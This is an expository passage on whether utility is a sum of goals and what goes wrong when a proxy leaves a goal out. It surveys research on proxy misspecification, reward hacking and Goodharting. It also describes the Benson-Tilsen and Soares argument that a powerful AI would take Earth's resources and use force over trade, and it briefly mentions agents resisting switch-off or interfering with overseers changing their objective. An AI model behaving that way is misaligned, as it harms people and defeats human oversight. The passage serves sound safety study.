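Paul Weirich's *Separability* (2015) suggests a reply to both. Weirich holds that utility adds up over an agent's *basic intrinsic attitudes*, which are desires and aversions toward things for their own sake that do not derive from other such desires. The wish for a working pump is not one of them, because it derives from the wish for irrigated plants, which derives from further wishes. Weirich illustrates complementarity with a pair of gloves. A right glove is a good addition to a left glove but not to another right one. If the agent wants gloves only for warm hands, the list of basic desires includes warm hands but not gloves, and the interaction disappears.

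Weirich's claim is stronger than Debreu's theorem. The theorem shows that a sum can reproduce a ranking, while Weirich claims that the desire for a whole is as strong as the desires for its parts added together. This is because he defines utility as the strength of a rational ideal agent's desire, rather than as whatever numbers fit the agent's preferences. He argues from the agent's reasons. Suppose an agent wants both health and wisdom for their own sake, and gives health greater weight. Health keeps its greater weight whichever other basic desires come true, because the reasons for wanting health and wisdom do not depend on those other desires. Weirich denies that this is circular, since independent reasons differ from independent utilities.

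A sum also requires the reasons to determine how much wisdom adds, not only whether it adds less than health. When outcomes are certain, the agent with substitutes and weights of 0.7 ranks them exactly as a sum would, but when they are uncertain, it prefers its goals not to succeed and fail together. Weirich therefore needs a stronger assumption, that the reasons for wanting wisdom make the desire for it equally strong whatever else the agent has. A follower of Moore would reject that assumption for cases like the painting and the music.

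The difficulty is clearest in a principle Weirich discusses, the *interchange of equivalents*. Replacing one part of a whole with another of equal value should leave the value of the whole unchanged. In Chisholm's example, suppose the duplicate painting is replaced with a different one that is just as good. Each part is worth as much as before, but the whole is better because the person now sees two different paintings. Weirich's principle has a proviso that covers this case. It applies only if the new part does not interact with the others to "generate an additional part". Variety could count as that additional part, and the value of the whole would then again be a sum, the value of the two paintings plus the value of variety.

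The same proviso matters for a weaker claim that Weirich defends in *Intrinsic Utility's Compositionality* (2015). The claim is that the intrinsic utility of everything that would happen if the agent chose an option depends only on the intrinsic utilities of the option's consequences and of other events. It doesn't specify how those utilities combine. They could be multiplied, for example, so the claim is compatible with the kind of interaction that Kagan describes. Chisholm's example conflicts even with this weaker claim unless variety goes on the list as a separate item.

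### A missing desire or a renamed interaction

It is fine to add variety as a goal if the person really wants it. The diner who did not want steak or chicken two nights running may also choose varied music and holidays. One desire for variety would then explain several interactions and predict new ones. But adding a desire for "this painting together with this piece of music" just because the original sum gave the wrong answer only renames the interaction term.

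Without some limit on what counts as a desire, the claim that utility is a sum can never be false. With ten yes-or-no parameters, a designer can list a separate goal for every nonempty group of them, 1,023 in all, and reproduce any utility function exactly. Weirich assumes that basic attitudes concern only parts of a possible world, which excludes a desire for one complete outcome but not desires for large combinations, such as nine of the ten parameters together. Any further limit has to come from requiring that the reasons for desires be independent, and it is hard to say when a reason for wanting two things together is independent of the reasons for wanting each.

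*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explicitly suggests treating separability, its word for these independence conditions, as a test for basic desires. If an agent's preferences over a list of attributes are not separable, the list does not contain all the agent's basic desires. This gives a designer a reason to look for a missing or badly chosen attribute, and asking "why does it matter?" can prompt the same search. But using separability to find desires is not evidence that people's desires combine by addition.

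The book's argument for the rule is also too weak to justify a sum. The book argues that if someone wants happiness for its own sake, more happiness should always be an improvement when everything else the person cares about stays the same. This makes each attribute independent of the others only when the attributes are taken one at a time, and the example of the commuter's cars, bicycles and petrol showed that a sum requires more than that.

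Adding attributes can also make the test impossible to carry out. One of the book's exercises describes someone who cares about the pleasure of four friends, including themselves, and prefers equal levels. This person ranks (2, 2, 2, 2) above (2, 2, 2, 8), although one friend has more pleasure in the second case and nobody has less. If we add equality as a fifth attribute, we can say that more pleasure is always good and that the loss of equality outweighs it here. But the four levels of pleasure determine how equal they are, so nobody can raise one level from an equal starting point and keep equality the same, which is the comparison needed to test for a basic desire.

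Weirich's reply therefore works for the pumps and the gloves, where the interaction comes from how things produce what the agent wants. For variety and equality, the reply moves the interaction into the list of desires. This may describe the agent's motives better, but a program still has to calculate the level of variety from both meals, or the level of equality from all four levels of pleasure. The result is a term over a group of the original parameters in a generalized additive sum, whether the designer calls it an interaction or a goal.

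## What happens when the sum leaves a goal out

Leaving a goal out of the sum is the opposite error from counting it twice. The goal gets a weight of zero, so the agent will accept any effect on it that raises the rest of the sum. In the earlier greenhouse example, irrigating late in the season lowers the total by 0.025. If the designer forgets the water term, which accounts for a loss of 0.06, the same irrigation raises the total by 0.035. The agent will keep irrigating until the tank is empty or the extra tomatoes are no longer worth the pumping.

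The sum still works when one action affects several goals, as long as each of those goals has a term. When a term is missing, a better optimiser can do more damage. If the sum includes growing tomatoes but not saving water, for example, a better optimiser finds more ways to grow extra tomatoes by using more water.

### A proxy with too few parameters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when leaving out a goal must eventually do more harm than good. In its model, a state s of the world has L parameters, and the owner's true utility U rises with each of them. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states are possible. C also rises with each parameter, so once the agent reaches the limit, it can raise one parameter only by lowering another. Each parameter has a lowest possible level.

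The designer gives the agent a *proxy*, a utility function that depends on only some of the L parameters. The agent then changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, and the proxy either reaches its maximum or grows without limit.

If the agent settles on a final state, every parameter missing from the proxy is at its lowest level. An agent with some water left could still raise the proxy by using a little of that water to increase the harvest, so it would not settle in that state.

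This may still leave the owner better off than before. Let x be the harvest and y the water reserve, both in units above or below their normal levels, with

U = −2^(−x) − 2^(−y) and x + y ≤ 0.

Each unit a parameter falls below normal doubles the loss from it, and each unit it rises above normal halves that loss. The proxy contains only the harvest term, −2^(−x). The agent starts with a poor harvest and a large water reserve, and converts water into tomatoes one for one.

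| Harvest x | Water y | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −4 | −4.25 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −0.25 | −4.25 |
| 5 | −5 | −0.03 | −32.03 |
| 10 | −10 | −0.001 | −1,024.001 |

The proxy improves from each row of the table to the next, while true utility rises at first and then falls sharply. The owner's outcome depends on how low the water can go. If the tank is empty at y = −1, the agent stops with a true utility of −2.5, which is better than the −4.25 it started with. If the reserve can fall to −10, the agent lowers true utility by almost 1,000 units to gain the last 0.03 of proxy.

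### When the loss is certain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns any continuous proxy that rises with each of its parameters. For any level of utility u, however low, the agent eventually pushes true utility down to u or below if an omitted parameter can fall far enough. The theorem holds exactly when, for every u, the possible states worth at least u form a *compact* set, which here means that no parameter can grow or shrink without limit within the set. An agent that moves far enough in any direction then reaches states that are either impossible or worth less than u.

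The proof builds on the argument about leftover water. By compactness, one of the possible states worth at least u has the highest proxy score among them. From that state, the agent can still lower an omitted parameter and raise one in the proxy, which pushes the score above that maximum. An agent that keeps improving the proxy therefore eventually passes the maximum, and from then on true utility is below u.

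Diminishing returns are enough to make the set compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of parameter i as

(∂U/∂si) / (∂C/∂si),

the utility gained per unit of the constraint used up. The set is compact if U and C are both sums over the parameters, each sensitivity falls towards zero as its parameter rises, and the slopes of C stay above some positive number. The harvest and water example meets all these conditions.

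With constant exchange rates, the harm depends on which goal the proxy leaves out. Suppose U = x + 2y, where x is the tomato harvest and y is water, with the same constraint x + y ≤ 0. If the proxy counts only the harvest, the agent keeps giving up one unit of water for each extra unit of tomatoes, and each trade lowers U by 1, without limit. If the proxy counts only water, the agent makes the opposite trade, and U rises without limit.

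In all these examples, true utility is a sum, so the problem is the missing term, not the additive form. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the same point with a system that recommends content. Its true utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The best state has each parameter at 5, for a total of 20. Optimizing a proxy made of revenue and engagement pushes those two to about 7.1 and the others to 0, for a total of 14.1. When the system started with high diversity and well-being, optimizing any of the six pairs of parameters as a proxy eventually lowered true utility.

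### Holding the rest still, or changing the proxy

One remedy is to make the agent keep every omitted parameter at its starting level. If the designer defines the proxy as U with the omitted parameters fixed at those levels, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. But the agent can make gains only if it still has something to trade. In the two-parameter example, holding water at 2 leaves no room for a larger harvest, so the agent can do nothing. The agent must also avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

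The other remedy is for the owner to replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the agent off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the agent could destroy any amount of water for a tiny gain in harvest before the owner can react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* agent, which lowers omitted parameters only to raise the proxy. If the owner puts the most sensitive parameters in the proxy, small improvements in the proxy also improve true utility.

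At the start of the example, the harvest is 16 times as sensitive as the water. The owner names the harvest and stops the agent when the two sensitivities are equal, at x = 0 and y = 0, which is the best possible state. With more parameters, the guarantee can end before the agent reaches the best state. If the proxy can include J parameters, the guarantee ends when the J + 1 most sensitive ones are equally sensitive. Combining the two remedies makes the process converge to the best state. In each round, the owner names only the most and the least sensitive parameters, and the agent holds the others fixed.

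The agent must not change the world faster than the owner can respond, or interfere with the owner's ability to change the proxy. The owner must also know how sensitive the omitted parameters are, which is easier than writing a complete utility function but doesn't help with a parameter the owner has never thought of.

Adding a term for everything that seems useful is risky too. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for a means to the real goal can lead to severe misalignment. Suppose a proxy reward gives 100 points for reaching the real goal, followed by 99 steps that earn nothing, and 5 points for every step spent holding on to the means. An agent that maximises its average proxy reward never pursues the real goal, because doing so would earn only about 1 point per step rather than 5.

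### Regions the agent does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, study an agent whose utility is a sum over regions of the universe,

U(s) = U1(s1) + ... + Un(sn),

where si is the final state of region i. The agent acts separately in each region, and what happens in one region affects another only through a shared pool of resources, such as energy or machines. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if the region's term is constant, which has the same effect as leaving the term out.

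Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent will often take resources from a region it is indifferent to. They call a plan for one region a *cheap lunch* if it produces new resources and returns everything it borrowed. If an optimal plan leaves enough resources unused to carry out a cheap lunch in such a region, some optimal plan takes resources from the region, though another may leave it alone. But if the new resources make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, every optimal plan takes resources from the region, because the region's term in the sum is constant and can't offset the gain.

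Adding a small term for the region may not prevent this. If that term can vary by at most Δ, every optimal plan still interferes with the region when interfering raises the rest of the sum by more than Δ.

In their example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1 or back. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. Suppose region A has the bits 0, 0, 0 and a weight of 1. Region H, where people live, has the bits 1, 0, 1, which is how they want them.

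| Weight of H | Best plan | Region H afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Burn all of H and turn all of A into 1s | Destroyed |
| 0.5 | The same | Destroyed |
| 2 | Burn two bits of A, and turn the third and the 0 in H into 1s | 1, 1, 1 |

No weight preserves H in the state its inhabitants prefer. To protect H, the designer needs a term that is highest when H is in that state.

The result assumes that extra resources never take away an option, that taking them uses up less than they yield, that the agent can find the best plan, and that something outside H is still worth improving. If region A already consisted of 1s, an agent with a weight of 0 for H would gain nothing by burning H, though it would have no reason not to.

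Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful AI system would take the Earth's resources as long as it gained more from them than it used up in taking them, even if it could find plenty elsewhere. They are answering some critics who say that such a system would use the resources elsewhere and ignore humanity. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10^7 joules of sunlight a day and holds another 10^8 joules in living matter. By the same reasoning, the system would trade with people only if it gained more from trade than from force. These conclusions apply to an ideal maximiser, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model cannot be used to predict when a system of limited ability would start to behave this way.

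### Linear, concave and target-range terms

A designer who cannot list every goal might hope to limit the damage by changing the shape of the terms already in the sum. Suppose a tank holds 1,200 litres for tomatoes, peppers and a frog pond, and the designer forgets the pond. Tomatoes have a weight of 0.6 and peppers 0.4. The table shows how an agent would divide the water, in hundreds of litres, where r is the amount a goal receives and t is its target.

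| Partial utility | Tomatoes | Peppers | Left for the pond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: r | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Concave: √r | 8.3 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Target: −(r − t)², with targets of 4 and 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Target: −(r − t)², with targets of 9 and 6 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 0 |

A *concave* partial utility has diminishing returns. It protects the peppers, which the linear sum leaves unprotected, but not the pond, which has no term in the sum. This supports the objection that concavity protects only goals that already have a term. So do the theorems about proxies, which cover every continuous proxy that keeps rising, however slowly. For example, the harvest proxy −2^(−x) is concave and never exceeds 0, but the agent still drains the reserve for smaller and smaller gains.

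Concavity can make a term with a small weight more effective. If the designer includes the pond with a weight of only 0.1, an agent maximizing the linear sum still leaves it dry, while one maximizing the concave sum gives it about 23 litres.

When a partial utility has a target, overshooting the target lowers that partial utility. Roland Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, compares such goals to *homeostasis*, the way an organism keeps its temperature or hydration within a healthy range. He suggests subtracting a penalty for each goal, equal to the weighted square of its deviation from the target. The utility is then still a sum of terms that each depend on one parameter. An agent that has to make 100 paperclips can then stop at about 100, and it has less reason to resist being switched off.

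The theorem about proxies does not apply here, because the sum stops rising once the targets are met. The pond can therefore keep 500 litres in the third row of the table, but only because the targets are low enough. Spilling that water would not lower the sum. An agent that is unsure whether it will reach its targets may also hoard water in case of drought. Pihlakas warns that a target the agent can never reach could take up all its effort, and that an agent with an excessive safety goal might use unlimited resources checking that it is safe.

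### When a wrong sum does limited damage

Concavity is more useful when every goal has a term but the weights are wrong. Suppose the owner's true weights are 0.4 for tomatoes and 0.6 for peppers, the reverse of the designer's. With linear terms, the agent gives all the water to the tomatoes and gets a utility of 4.8 when 7.2 was possible, a loss of one third. With square roots, the same mistake loses about 8% of the possible utility.

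Stuart Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) examines a similar problem. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In Armstrong's example, a robot can move between three squares in a row. It is unsure whether the correct reward function gives reward for turns on the left square or on the right one, and left is slightly more likely. It maximises its expected reward by going left and staying there. Armstrong argues that this is less foolish than it looks. Before the probabilities are known, someone who favours the right square would also accept the rule of staying on the likelier square, since each side is equally likely to benefit from it and moving back and forth wastes turns in the middle.

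If each further turn on a square is worth slightly less than the one before, and the robot discounts future rewards, its best policy is to keep returning to both squares. Armstrong thinks people fear the one-sided outcome because they know their own values have diminishing returns. For example, a world with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both.

Armstrong concludes that we need not unduly fear such an optimiser if it weights the candidate reward functions by their probabilities, puts them on comparable scales and includes any diminishing returns. The true reward function must also be among the candidates, and not at an unfair disadvantage. He considers this condition the hardest to ensure, and leaving out a goal violates it. If no candidate includes the pond, no mixture of them does. In a comment on the post, he adds that diminishing returns cannot solve cases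 where progress on one goal directly undoes progress on another.

### Gridworld tests of concave sums

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) tested concave sums on small reinforcement-learning tasks in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*. In one task, a robot delivers bottles and may drop some on the way. Dropped bottles break in one version, and in another the robot can pick them up. In the other tasks, it has to reach a goal without leaving doors open behind it, or without pushing a box into a corner (Sokoban).

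The learner received one reward for finishing quickly and another that penalised its impact on the surroundings. A separate score, hidden from the learner, measured its performance, taking any lasting damage into account. The concave function was ln(x + 1) for positive values and 1 − e^(−x) for negative ones, so losses counted more heavily as they grew. The table gives average scores after training, including runs in which the researchers multiplied the impact reward by 0.01 or 100.

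| Task | Linear | Concave | Linear, impact × 0.01 | Concave, impact × 0.01 | Linear, impact × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 27.4 | 36.0 | 26.4 | 7.0 | 36.0 |
| Doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 43.0 |
| Sokoban | −4.0 | 4.4 | −4.0 | −4.0 | 40.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 43.7 | 43.6 |

With the original rewards, the concave sum did better than the linear sum on three tasks and about equally well on the fourth. Multiplying the impact reward by 0.01, which nearly deletes it, eliminated this advantage. This is the study's closest test of an omitted goal, and the result is consistent with the objection. With a factor of 0.1, the concave sum still scored 43 on the doors task, against 25 for the linear sum, but it did worse on breakable bottles.

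The last column suggests that much of the concave sum's advantage came from giving more weight to impact. A linear sum with a large enough impact reward did equally well on the first two tasks and far better on Sokoban. A rival method, which applies a threshold to impact before factoring in speed, also scored 40 on Sokoban without any rescaling.

In another test, learners had to collect both food and drink. The linear learner settled on one, while the concave learners alternated. When Smith and colleagues added a very valuable supply of gold, the logarithmic learner spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it, while a learner whose utility levels off completely spent only 40. So a designer who flattens the terms to restrain an agent may also stop it from taking opportunities the owner would want.

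### Language models with several bounded goals

Writing down a concave or target-range utility does not ensure that an agent will maximise it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on 100-step simulations, with ten trials per model. At each step, the model saw the current levels, its past actions and a separate reward for each goal, and replied with the amounts to consume or harvest.

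Both models largely succeeded when they had one goal with a target. When they had two independent goals of this kind, they often managed well for a while and then drove one level far past its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini began increasing its consumption by about five units each step, and by the end the level was almost 11,000 above a target of 100. Near the end, consuming 325 units earned 325 points, while the penalty for excess was more than 100,000 points per step.

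The models also failed when they could divide ten units per step freely between two goals with diminishing returns. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to the first goal from step 11 onwards and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. The reward for each goal was logarithmic, so at those totals another ten units would have added almost seven times as much reward on the second goal as on the first. Telling the models to balance the goals helped, but some trials still failed.

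Every goal in these simulations had its own reward, as advocates of vector rewards recommend, so an omitted term did not cause the failures. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied their own recent actions or learned to favour one goal from training on linear sums, but they did not test either explanation. They report examples of failures rather than overall failure rates, and the results may not apply to newer and much more capable models.

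Because of its training, a language model may also protect things that its instructions leave out. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) examines whether ecologically sound decisions survive pressure, such as a quota, a threat to decommission the model or an instruction to treat one metric as the sole objective. The last of these amounts to telling the model to give every other parameter a weight of zero. The worry is that a model that protects life in simple dilemmas may irreversibly destroy poorly understood living systems under such pressure.
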